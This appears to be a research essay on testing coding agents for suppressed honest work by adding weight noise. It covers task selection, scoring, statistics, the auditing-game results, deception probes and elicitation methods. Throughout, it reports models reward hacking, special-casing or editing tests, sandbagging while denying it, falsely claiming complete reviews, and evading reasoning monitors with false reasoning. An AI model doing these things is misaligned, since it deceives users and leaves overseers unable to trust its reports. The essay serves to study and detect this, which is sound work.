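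Written reasoning has a similar weakness. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow a short constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. By the end, it answered them about as often as a copy that had never learned the constitution. Before 92% of its harmful answers, it argued that its rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The copy without the constitution argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. The two models had much the same reward and final behaviour, but the one trained on the constitution appeared far more deliberate because it had a rule to argue around.

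### When diligence breaks first

Noise can also disrupt good behaviour. If an agent's diligence only weakly overrides a readiness to take shortcuts, noise will make it cut more corners. In the earlier score formula, the suppressed share s would grow with the noise level, and the honest-solution rate would fall faster than the agent's skill.

Khursheed and colleagues show that reward can override trained restraint on coding tasks. When they trained GPT-OSS 20B in coding environments with loopholes, its hacking rate on the impossible version of LiveCodeBench rose from 3% to 38%. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to hack, but they kept some restraint, hacking less than GPT-OSS on written tasks unlike the coding environments. Khursheed and colleagues also review earlier studies in which only some trained virtues lasted through later training. These results don't measure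 resistance to random noise, but they give reason to doubt that diligence is always the sturdier behavior.

The fine-tuned Qwen model seldom used the new exploits unless asked. Noise that weakened this restraint without harming the model's coding could plausibly make it hack more. An evaluator who expected noise only to expose hidden honesty would misread that result.

Diligence is even more fragile on long tasks, because the agent has to keep going at every step. Suppose an agent working through 80 files has a 0.1% chance of stopping at each one. It will finish about 92% of the time. If noise raises that chance to 1%, it will finish only about 45% of the time. Now suppose a lazy agent stops after 11 files on average, which means it has about a 9% chance of stopping at each. Noise would have to cut that chance to less than 0.9% for the agent to finish even half the time. Making a diligent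 agent fail therefore takes a much smaller change in the chance of stopping than making a lazy agent finish. This calculation assumes the agent makes a separate decision at each file. If it decides at the start to inspect only a sample, noise might need to change just that one decision.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have added weight noise to a model that special-cases tests or stops early. The closest case is the coding model that Jang and colleagues trained to fail on cue, but it wrote faulty programs because its training examples contained them, not because doing so raised a test score or saved effort.

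The model in *Steering RL Training* would be a better subject. It learned to replace the tests because this earned a reward, without any examples or instructions, and the original Qwen3-4B almost never did it. The training environment is public, so other researchers could reproduce the model cheaply. The model was trained through a LoRA adapter, which a tester would need to merge into the main weights before adding noise, so that the noise doesn't specifically target the habit of replacing tests.

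## Setting up the test for a coding agent

A noise test on a coding agent needs tasks that the agent can do but often does badly, and a score that rises only when it does them properly. The evaluator should settle both before adding any noise, because choosing them after seeing the results can make the score appear to rise even if the noise had no effect.

### Choosing the tasks

The first step is to find tasks the model can solve honestly. Impossible tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench* are unsuitable, because noise could make an agent cheat less on them but could never make it write a better program. A solvable task may still be too hard for the model. Zhao and colleagues supply a reference program for each of their 30 tasks that passes both the visible and the held-out tests. This proves that the tasks can be solved, but not that a particular agent can solve them. On the 145 well-posed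 problems in *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues classed 35% of Claude Code's submissions as honest attempts that failed. On problems where honest attempts fail, the model may be unable to write a better program, with or without noise.

To check that the agent can solve a task honestly, the evaluator can run it several times without noise and with clear instructions. The evaluator might tell the agent that its program must work for all valid inputs, that the visible tests are only examples, and that it should report anything it could not finish. The evaluator then keeps the tasks that the agent solves honestly in at least some of these runs. The runs also show how much honest performance there is to recover. If the agent's honest-solution rate is 70% with clear instructions and 30% with ordinary ones, the gap is 40 percentage points, and closing it would give an improvement ratio of about 2.3.

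Choosing tasks by a single run under each prompt can create a false gap between the two prompts' scores. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, whatever the instructions. The evaluator runs each task once under each prompt and keeps those where only the clearly instructed run succeeded, about a quarter of them. On these tasks, the agent seems to score 0% with ordinary instructions, but in new runs it will score about 50%. Noise that did nothing would therefore appear to raise the score from 0% to about 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator should discard the runs used for selection and measure the noise-free score again.

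Greenblatt found that some agents cut corners even under clear instructions. When an agent does this, the evaluator can give it the parts of the task one at a time. An agent that completes every part has the component skills, but it may still be unable to manage the whole task.

Testing an agent for laziness requires tasks that give it no innocent reason to stop early. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service. They made sure the files for each task would fit in every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

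### Scoring honest solutions

The score on the visible tests can't be used to detect special-casing, because a special-casing agent already does well on them. Zhao and colleagues found that every model could reach nearly full marks on their visible tests, while held-out scores varied widely. If noise made such an agent attempt honest solutions, its visible score might fall. The test therefore depends on whether the honest-solution rate rises.

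Gabor and colleagues tried three ways to detect cheating. They withheld 30% of each problem's test cases (at most ten), asked language models to judge the submitted code, and checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files. They then reviewed the flagged submissions by hand.

The held-out tests flagged 14 programs that had passed all the visible tests. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts, three of which were too slow and one of which missed an edge case. Failing a held-out test is therefore weak evidence of cheating. This matters little for the honest-solution rate, since a program that fails is not a solution even if it was an honest attempt. A bigger problem is that three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. More varied held-out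 tests would help, and Zhao and colleagues use an average of 93 per task.

The judges did very well on the well-posed problems. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But going by the reported percentages, Codex and Claude Code together hard-coded answers to only four of these problems. A judge that missed a quarter of all hacks would still have about a 32% chance of catching all four. The human reviewers also looked mainly at flagged submissions, so a hack that every method missed would not have counted as an error.

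Judges looked less accurate in a larger check. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four judges on 1,577 coding samples. The best, Kimi K2.5, caught 87% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the other samples. GLM 5.1 caught only 67% and wrongly flagged 4.2%.

Errors like these make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose noise turns a share Δ of an agent's programs from special-cased to honest, and a judge catches a share r of special-cased programs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones. The honest-solution rate according to the judge then rises by only

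(r − f) × Δ.

A true rise of 20 percentage points would show up as 16.5 points with Kimi K2.5 and 12.6 with GLM 5.1. The held-out tests will reduce this loss by catching some of the hacks that the judge misses. The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate at every noise level. Noisy models may write clumsier hacks that are easier to spot, so a person should check a sample of programs from each level without knowing the level.

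Detecting edits was the least informative method in *EvilGenie*. Gemini CLI edited the test script once, removing the time limit, and deleted the test files five times after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. All six of its programs were correct. Edits can still matter on other tasks, and the safest precaution is to score the final program where the agent can't interfere. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) does this with two scorers. The agent can read the first and sometimes edit it, while the second runs in an isolated container on data the agent never sees.

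None of this catches an agent that finds a published solution and copies it, because the copied program will pass the held-out tests. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) instructs its judge to count this as cheating, but to allow an agent to look up knowledge that helps it work out its own answer. The evaluator can avoid the problem by blocking internet access.

A program should count as honest only if it passes the held-out tests in a clean copy of the project and the judge finds no special-casing. The evaluator also has to decide before the sweep how to treat heuristic solutions. Claude Code used them on about a fifth of the well-posed problems, so changing the rule afterwards could easily create or remove a rise in the honest-solution rate. The simplest policy is to exclude them from that rate and report them separately.

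### Counting completed work

An agent's own report can't be used to score laziness. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52% of the steps they had failed. They did the same in 73% of the steps they had passed, so these reports barely distinguish failed steps from passed ones. Tests written by the agent are also unreliable. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max violated the standard in its workspace by reversing the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written.

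The length of a run is also a poor measure of progress, because noise can make an agent repeat itself. An agent that opens the same 11 files five times has done no more of the job than one that opens them once. The score should count the distinct parts of the task that the agent completed.

Smyth and colleagues do this for file reviews. They count a file as touched if a tool showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file, and they count each file only once. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's final response either claimed a full review or didn't disclose that it was incomplete.

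Noise could raise this score without improving the work, since an agent can touch every file by printing them all with one command and ignoring the output. The tasks therefore also need a check on the result. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. So few defects per task are too coarse a measure to use alone, but if noise increases the number of files touched but not the number of defects reported, it has probably not made the agent more diligent.

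When a task is to build something, the evaluator can check each part of the finished product. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) measured the share of "local goals" that agents had met by the end of long business tasks. The average fell from 90.4% on the shortest tasks to 46.8% on the longest. Some of this looks like laziness. In 54.0% of the failed runs on the longest tasks where the agent submitted a final answer, it had met less than a quarter of the goals and had more than half of its allowed tool calls left.

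Partial scores can also detect smaller changes. On the longest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the local goals but completed no whole task. An all-or-nothing score would stay at zero unless noise fixed every failure in a task. But an agent can also raise a partial score by doing more of the easy parts. Lazy agents tend to skip the hard parts, so the evaluator should list those in advance and score them separately.

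Each part needs a check of what the user would experience. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page sent its own limit of 100 with each search, so the new default had no effect, but a check for the edited line would have passed.

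### Prompts and comparison models

The agent should do the same tasks under three prompts. The main, neutral prompt describes the job without inviting or forbidding shortcuts.

The second prompt asks for shortcuts, for example by saying that the code only has to pass the visible tests. It serves as a positive control, a case where the test ought to work, because earlier experiments found that noise usually raises the scores of models told to underperform. If noise fails to raise the honest-solution rate under this prompt, the noise levels, tasks or scoring are probably unsuitable, and a flat result under the neutral prompt would mean very little. If noise does raise the rate, that shows only that the set-up can detect underperformance caused by a prompt, which is easier to disrupt than a trained habit.

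The third prompt forbids shortcuts. If the agent obeys, the evaluator can compare how noise affects the same weights with and without corner-cutting. But not every agent obeys. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule in the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's rate of shortcuts from 62% to 38%, while a DeepSeek model's rate went from 51% to 59%, a difference within the margins of error.

The prompts should differ as little as possible. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues ruled out prompt length as the cause of their results by changing only one number, the maximum percentage of questions the model was allowed to get right. Noise improved the score by more than 10% for every limit below 70%. Tice and colleagues also found that Mistral Large stopped underperforming, without any noise, when they removed a phrase about its answers being monitored from its instructions.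 Because a model can be this sensitive to wording, two or three versions of each prompt are worth testing before the sweep.

An honest comparison model should go through the same procedure. The best choice is the model from which the suspect was trained. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that even the effects of different prompts helped to identify sandbagging once each model was compared with its original. However, the paper notes that an auditor is unlikely to have a model of similar ability that is known to be benign. Someone who trains a corner-cutting model for an experiment can avoid this problem by training a second copy without the loophole.

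Everything else should stay the same across prompts and noise levels, including the agent software, reasoning effort and tools. Noise can slow an agent down, so the evaluator should set a generous time limit and record how often runs reach it. Gabor and colleagues allowed ten minutes per problem and suggest that an agent given more time might have replaced an early hard-coded answer with a correct one. Any helper agents must also use the noisy weights, because helpers running on the original weights would hide much of the effect. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 delegated work to helpers in 74 of its 100 runs.

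### Adding the noise

Noise belongs in all the main layers, since the evaluator doesn't know where a suppression mechanism would be. The evaluator can add it directly to the stored weights, or leave them unchanged and attach a random LoRA adapter to each linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix). Tice and colleagues used adapters for their slower experiments because existing software runs models with adapters quickly. For a coding agent, the evaluator could load the model once and switch between small adapter files for the different seeds and noise levels.

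Adapters also suit models with compressed weights. If 8-bit storage spreads 256 possible values over a range of 0.2, neighbouring values are about 0.0008 apart. Rounding the weights again would nearly always remove noise with σ = 0.0001 added directly to them.

The two methods need different noise levels to disturb the weights equally. By the earlier calculation, the product of an adapter's two random matrices has entries with standard deviation √r × σ_LoRA², where r is the rank and σ_LoRA is the noise level in each matrix. The software then multiplies this product by a scaling factor s from the adapter's settings, so the noise that reaches each weight has standard deviation

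σ_direct = s × √r × σ_LoRA²,

and solving for the adapter's noise level gives

σ_LoRA = √(σ_direct / (s√r)).

Adapter software usually sets s to α/r, where α is a number the user chooses. With α = 1, the formula becomes

σ_LoRA = r^(1/4) × √σ_direct,

which is the conversion that Tice and colleagues give. They derive it by assuming an extra factor of r² between the variances of adapter noise and direct noise, and a scaling factor of 1/r would account for that factor exactly. For r = 8 and σ_direct = 0.005, the result is 1.68 × 0.0707, or about 0.12.

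Using 0.12 with a different setting would produce far too much noise, as the table shows for an adapter of rank 8.

| Setting α | Scaling factor s | Adapter noise needed for σ = 0.005 | Weight noise if the evaluator uses 0.12 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.119 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

Tice and colleagues saw models become incoherent when noise exceeded 0.01. An evaluator who used that much noise would see the agent's performance collapse and might conclude that noise only harms it.

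Even with the right conversion, the two kinds of noise still differ. A rank-8 adapter concentrates the change to a matrix in eight directions, while direct noise spreads it over thousands. Tice and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3-8B with a short version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the results largely overlapped. An evaluator can make the same comparison with a few hundred short coding problems before starting the agent runs.

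### Why long tasks leave less room for noise

Noise that barely affects a single answer can ruin a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, and any mistake spoils the result, it completes an n-step task with probability qⁿ. The table shows how this probability changes when noise lowers q from 99% to 98%.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step | Factor by which the unsuppressed share must grow to break even |
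|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 1.66 |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 7.6 |

The last column follows from the earlier formula, in which the honest score is the skill multiplied by the share of tasks free of suppression. On a task of 50 steps, that share would have to grow by two thirds to offset the extra mistakes. An agent that works honestly on 61% of tasks couldn't show a gain at this noise level, even if the noise removed the suppression completely. Only weaker noise could reveal suppression in such an agent, but it may not be strong enough to disrupt it.

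Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so their scores should fall more slowly than this. In *SkillHorizon*, agents that failed a check on a goal passed it within three more attempts 84.4% of the time on the shortest tasks and 69.6% of the time on the longest. Liu and colleagues did not add noise, and noise would probably make recovery harder too.

Shorter tasks avoid this problem but may give the agent less reason to cut corners. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 percentage points when the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. The best tasks are therefore the shortest ones on which the agent still cuts corners often. File reviews have an advantage because a mistake on one file usually doesn't affect the work on the others. An agent that handles each file correctly 98% of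 the time will get about 98% of the files right, however many there are.

### A cheaper search

Agent runs are too slow for the fine-grained sweep that worked for short questions. Counting zero, that sweep has 101 levels. With five seeds and 200 tasks, that comes to

101 × 5 × 200 = 101,000 runs.

At ten minutes each, the runs would take almost two years one after another, or about 22 days with 32 running at once. By comparison, Tice and colleagues estimated that all their experiments, mostly on short questions, cost $2,600. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that estimating the ratio properly is expensive on long agent tasks.

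A two-stage search takes much less compute. The first stage is a screen with eight noise levels, five seeds and 40 tasks, or 1,600 runs, which take a little over eight hours with 32 at once. Each nonzero level should be a fixed multiple of the one before, because the best level can vary widely between models. Tice and colleagues found the largest improvement at σ = 0.0004 for one model, 0.0012 for another and 0.0052 for a third, a more than tenfold range. One suitable set is zero and seven levels that double from 0.000125 to 0.008. The screen will then include at least one level in any useful range that lies between 0.000125 and 0.008 and whose top is at least twice its bottom, but it could miss a narrower range.

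Five seeds are a compromise, since a single seed can miss a model that is underperforming. When models were told to underperform, 82% of single-seed sweeps produced a larger rise than any standard model showed. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, only 58% did. At that rate, five independent seeds would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one such rise. That chance could be much lower for a trained habit of cutting corners, so the evaluator should try more seeds before treating the absence of a rise as final.

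The screen can only suggest which combinations to test further. If the true honest-solution rate is 20% and noise has no effect, the standard error on 40 tasks is 6.3 percentage points. If the runs were also independent, the best of the 35 noisy combinations would score about 33% by luck alone, or about 1.7 times the true rate.

The second stage therefore uses new tasks. The evaluator might take the five best combinations of seed and level from the screen, run each on 200 new tasks, and run the original model on the same tasks five times. That adds 2,000 runs. The evaluator should then compare the averages of the two groups.

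Both stages together take 3,600 runs for one model and one prompt. Testing the suspect with three prompts and the comparison model with a neutral prompt takes 14,400 runs, or about three days with 32 runs at once. Full sweeps for the same four conditions would take 404,000 runs. The positive control, in which the prompt asks for shortcuts, should come first, so that the evaluator can revise the set-up after 1,600 runs if noise has no effect even there.

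### Who can run it

The test requires permission to change the weights, but not to see them. Tice and colleagues call this grey-box access. An outside evaluator could choose a seed and a noise level, and the developer could then run the altered model on its own computers without releasing any weights. For commercial agents such as Claude Code and Codex, the test therefore depends on the developer's cooperation.

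Anyone with suitable hardware can test an open-weight model, and some of these models cut corners even though no experimenter trained them to. In file reviews run by Smyth and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B touched every file in 43 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 42. At two bytes per weight, its 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes and fit on a single large graphics processor. Smyth and colleagues ran the model inside Claude Code by connecting Claude Code to a model provider, and an evaluator could connect Claude Code to a noisy copy in the same way. Tice and colleagues have added their method to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, which Gabor and colleagues used for some of their coding agents.

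## Reading the results and checking them another way

Several causes can produce the same honest-solution rate under noise, so the rate alone is not enough to identify the cause. In this invented example, an evaluator runs a coding agent on 200 fresh tasks, first with its original weights and then with noise added to them, using a seed and noise level chosen on other tasks. Without noise, the agent solves 50% of the tasks honestly, special-cases 40% and fails 10%. The table shows four ways that noise might change these figures.

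| Result | Solved honestly | Special-cased | Failed | Honest share of tasks not special-cased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before noise | 50% | 40% | 10% | 83% |
| Better work returns | 65% | 20% | 15% | 81% |
| Plain degradation | 42% | 38% | 20% | 68% |
| Breakdown | 35% | 15% | 50% | 41% |
| Diligence breaks first | 35% | 55% | 10% | 78% |

The last column gives the agent's success rate on the tasks where it didn't special-case, which is a rough measure of skill. The calculation assumes that every failure was an honest attempt, so someone should read a sample of the failed programs to check that they were.

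### When better work returns

In this result, special-casing halves while the agent's skill barely changes, as the suppression hypothesis predicts. The 15-point gain is larger than most gains that noise produced in honest models in earlier experiments.

How much such a rise should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often each kind of agent would produce one, which nobody has measured. Suppose the rise would appear in 30% of agents that suppress better work and 10% of agents that follow a learned policy. Seeing it would then triple the odds of suppression. An evaluator who thought suppression was 20% likely before the test would think it about 43% likely afterward, which justifies more tests but is too uncertain to conclude that the agent is suppressing better work.

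The main rival explanation is that the noise happened to push the agent into a better habit, such as reading the specification before writing any code. This can also happen with an honest model.

### Is a rise of 15 points real?

If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

so the rise would be about three standard errors. But the agent did the same 200 tasks both times, which calls for a paired comparison. Let b be the number of tasks it solved honestly only with noise, and c the number it solved honestly only without. McNemar's test uses

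z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and ignores tasks with the same result both times. Here b − c is 30, because the agent went from 100 honest solutions to 130. If 40 tasks improved and 10 got worse, z is 4.2. If 90 improved and 60 got worse, z is only 2.4, although the two percentages are the same. The red team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had to pass this test with 100 samples to show that a password really unlocked its models.

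McNemar's test covers only one noisy version. An evaluator who carries five versions forward should average each task's results separately with and without noise, then calculate the mean of the 200 differences and its standard error.

Comparing the suspect model's rise with an honest model's takes many more tasks. Suppose the honest model goes from 50% to 56% on the same 200 tasks. The suspect model has then gained nine points more. Even if only 50 tasks change result in each model, the standard error of that difference is about 4.9 points, so the difference is less than two standard errors. Reaching three standard errors would take more than 500 tasks.

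If noise disrupted suppression, most of the new honest solutions should come from tasks the agent had special-cased, not from tasks it had failed. The agent will solve some special-cased tasks honestly on a second try even without noise, so the evaluator should run the original weights twice to count how many change this way.

### When honest work declines

Plain degradation, where the agent special-cases about as often as before but does its honest work less well, slightly favours the learned-policy hypothesis. However, a suppression mechanism at least as robust to noise as the skill it suppresses would produce the same result. The fall from 50% to 42% is also only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, so the noise may not have affected honest work.

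Breakdown supports neither hypothesis. Special-casing falls from 40% to 15%, but the agent also fails half its tasks, so an evaluator who counted only hacks might wrongly report a success. Writing code that matches the visible tests takes some programming skill, and noise that damages this skill also makes the agent worse at cheating. The noise may have broken both a suppression mechanism and the skill, so the evaluator should repeat the run at lower noise levels. If the honest-solution rate rises above 50% at one of them, and does so again on new tasks, the result counts as better work returning.

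When diligence breaks first, the agent keeps most of its skill but takes more shortcuts. This result is evidence against suppressed honest work, about as strong as plain degradation, and it suggests that noise damaged the agent's restraint more easily than its programming skill. Alternatively, noise may have made honest solutions harder to find, leading the agent to special-case the tests after its first attempts failed. The failure rate would then stay at 10% because the agent had replaced failed attempts with hacks, and the 78% figure would overstate its remaining skill. Checking the logs for whether the agent tried a general solution first can separate these explanations. Other seeds are also worth checking.

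### Why a flat result is weak evidence

Finding no large rise is weak evidence against suppression unless the test catches most suppressing agents. With the rates assumed earlier, 70% of suppressing agents and 90% of learned-policy agents would show no large rise. An evaluator who initially put the probability of suppression at 20% would therefore lower it only to about 16%. If the test caught 90% of suppressing agents instead of 30%, the same result would lower the probability to below 3%.

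The test probably has low sensitivity to trained habits, because suppression can be spread across many layers, the right seed may be rare, and long tasks leave little room between too little noise and too much. Experimenters who added noise to the internal states of a password-locked mathematics model found no improvement on 32 problems when the model always wrote its most likely next token, even though they knew it had the skill.

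The positive control covers only agents prompted to underperform, so testing agents that were trained to cut corners, and whose skill when working honestly is already known, would give a better estimate of sensitivity.

### Training on one good example

When the noise result is unclear, the evaluator can test more directly whether the agent has the skill. In the auditing game, the blue team chose a question that a stronger Claude model answered correctly and the suspect model usually got wrong. It then trained the suspect on the stronger model's transcript for up to 64 passes and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the whole task. The researchers did some of the runs after the game, including all those on Intercode CTF and tic-tac-toe.

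The table gives some of the results. Baobab and Maple were honest models in the game, and the reference model was a small Meta model that the blue team knew to be honest.

| Model and task | Holding back? | Before | After one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | Yes | 75% | 92% |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | Yes | 31% | 59% |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | Yes | 28% | 64% |
| Cedar, BigCodeBench | Slightly | 44% | 53% |
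| Reference model, BigCodeBench | No | 39% | 47% |
| Reference model, BIG-Bench Hard | No | 61% | 71% |
| Baobab, GPQA Diamond | No | 55% | 65% |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | No | 28% | 98% |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | No | 5% | 59% |

Training on one example worked much better than noise on the same models. It raised both sandbagging models' performance to at least the level they reached with their passwords, and it led the blue team to catch Cedar. The blue team ran out of time before it could try the method on Oak's hacking tasks, where it would probably have exposed Oak.

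However, some honest models gained up to ten points on the ordinary benchmarks, and much more at tic-tac-toe. The tic-tac-toe opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example. On BigCodeBench, Cedar gained nine points and the honest reference model gained eight. Cedar had only about four points to recover there, so this result is little evidence of how the method would do on an agent that special-cases 40% of its tasks.

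Oak's rise of 36 points is harder to interpret, because its password had raised its score by only 13. The same training took the original Meta model from 57% to 63% on Intercode CTF, which is almost exactly where Oak ended up. The password probably left some of Oak's skill locked, and the example added a few points of ordinary improvement. If a developer still has the original model, comparing the two models after identical training is more informative than looking at the size of the gain.

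For a coding agent, the example should be a complete, honest piece of work, with a general solution and a truthful report. It should come from a different project than the test tasks, so that the agent can't copy the answer, but it should be the same kind of task, because examples from two other benchmarks didn't improve Oak's hacking score. The agent's own best run under clear instructions may be a better source than another model's work. The researchers warn that imitating a different model can disrupt a reasoning model's thinking.

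Training an agent on one example can test for hidden skill. A single transcript can hardly teach an agent to program, so a large gain on varied tasks means the agent already had most of the ability. But the gain doesn't show whether anything was suppressing that ability, because the training would also change a learned policy. An agent with a flat noise curve and a large gain from one example could be following a bad habit that is easy to retrain, or it could have a suppression mechanism that random noise didn't break.

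### Looking for deception inside the model

The blue team also trained probes to detect deception. It told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, added a true or false statement, and recorded the model's internal states. It then trained a probe on these states to tell the two conditions apart, and applied the probe to the model's answers on the evaluation tasks.

The probes gave high deception scores for Cedar on many tasks, and the scores fell when the researchers later supplied the password. The difference remained after they controlled for whether Cedar's answers were right. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, since Cedar's scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered. The blue team saw the high scores during the game but didn't trust them enough to flag Cedar.

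The probes also gave misleading scores for other models. The red team had trained honest Baobab to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits raised the probes' scores. Oak had the same habits, and its scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The blue team avoided one error by telling Oak to underperform. The deception score didn't rise, so they ignored that probe. But they grew suspicious of honest Maple because its scores were high compared with those from a handful of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set of conversations.

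At most, a probe gives evidence about whether the model is aware that its answer is false. A high score suggests that the model's internal state resembles its state when it plays a dishonest character, which could mean that it represents its answer as false. The score doesn't show that the model gave the false answer to achieve something.

A probe on a coding agent is most useful at the final report, where the agent either discloses a shortcut or claims to have finished. The evaluator should compare false reports with true ones on similar tasks, because special-cased code may set off a probe through its style alone, as double negatives did. The evaluator could also identify false reports independently of the probe by checking for missing files or hard-coded values.

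### Changing the prompt

Rewording the prompt takes fewer resources than training and can also reveal hidden skill, but honest models may improve too. The blue team tried 16 system prompts, including a psalm, a prayer and instructions to fail. Some apparently irrelevant text raised honest models' scores, and two of those models gained more than Cedar. Most of the blue team's wrong verdicts in the first phase came from relying on such gains.

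Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case of suppression in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. The Chinese open-weight models they tested often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. Their developers trained them to withhold it, but not for research purposes.

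One of the most reliable ways to get the truth was to put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive question. Putting replies to random chat requests there also helped considerably. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of their best methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information, not by encouraging honesty. Weight noise is supposed to work the same way.

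An evaluator could adapt this by filling a coding agent's context with several carefully completed tasks in one run and unrelated conversations of the same length in another. If only the careful work helps, the agent is probably imitating it. If both help about equally, the extra text may be disrupting something that depends on a fresh conversation. Either result would show hidden skill but not a motive for withholding it.

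Fine-tuning on general honesty also worked on the censored models. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller of two Qwen3 models revealed 26% of the relevant facts before this training and 73% after. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model. Examples written by the censored models generally worked better than examples from Western models, which is another reason to train a coding agent on its own honest runs.

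### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can provide evidence of awareness and occasionally of intent, and it is the most direct evidence of intent that an evaluator can easily obtain. If the agent writes that the hard-coded values are not a real solution but the user will probably not notice, it has recognised the shortcut and considered concealing it.

Reasoning that contains no such statement is much weaker evidence. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform without writing out a plan. Cacioli cites a finding by Li and colleagues that frontier models evaded monitors of their reasoning between 16% and 36% of the time by writing false reasoning.

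Investigators can also see intent where there is none. Yew, one of the honest models in the auditing game, was the small reference model with 300 layers added that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of that size to do better, found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. An AI agent that read transcripts for the team noted that Baobab had scored 49.9% on GPQA Diamond and suggested that the model had aimed for a score near 50%.

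The best transcripts to read are pairs from the same task, where the agent special-cased the tests without noise and solved the problem honestly with noise. The reader should look for the first point where the two runs diverge, without knowing which run had noise. If the agent with noise simply began by reading the specification, the noise probably changed a habit. If the agent without noise considered the honest solution and gave a reason to avoid it, that is evidence of awareness, and the reason may point to intent. The reader should also compare some pairs of noise-free runs that ended differently, to see how much agents diverge by chance.

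### Asking the agent about its work

The evaluator can also ask the agent what it did. With a lazy agent, the logs already show which files it opened, so its answer matters mainly as evidence of what it knows.

Direct questions about deception work poorly. In a trial round of the auditing game, sandbagging models admitted to being deceptive no more often than honest ones. When questioned by the red team, Oak consistently said that it was trying its hardest. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

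Confessions can be just as unreliable. Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models whether their last answer had contained anything inaccurate. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The models did much better when the question attributed the same answer to another model, judging it nearly as accurately as an uncensored model did.

A coding agent could review its own code and report in the same way, in a fresh conversation that attributes them to someone else. Spotting the special-casing would show that the agent can recognise the fault, but not that it noticed the fault while it was working.

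Cywiński and colleagues had more success when they wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. For a coding agent, the reply could begin "The parts I did not finish are". Because this opening assumes that something is unfinished, the evaluator should also use it after complete work and count how often the agent invents gaps.

Another method adds noise to a model before questioning it. Experimenters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a series of multiplication questions with two options each. A black square marked the right answer in every question except the last, where it marked the wrong one. The model usually followed the square, then justified its choice without mentioning it. When the experimenters added noise to the model's internal states at an early layer, it mentioned the square more often. When they removed the squares from the questions,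 the model never mentioned one, so the noise was not producing the words at random.

The experimenters added this noise to the internal states, not the weights, and counted an answer as faithful if it contained the words "square" and "mark". Some of these answers were muddled, and one mentioned the mark while also appealing to the standard rules of multiplication. The result still suggests that noise can sometimes bring out information that a model uses but leaves out of its explanation, which is relevant to whether the model is aware of that information. But the model could have omitted the square because people rarely give such reasons for an answer, without intending to conceal it.

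An evaluator could let a coding agent finish with its original weights, then load a noisy copy and ask it about the completed work. Noise added only at this stage can't have changed the work. But a noisy model might admit to anything, or react to the noise instead of the question. The second possibility is serious, judging by the title of *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). As a control, the evaluator could ask the noisy copy the same questions about runs in which the agent opened every file. If it reports skipping files in those runs too, its other confessions are very weak evidence.
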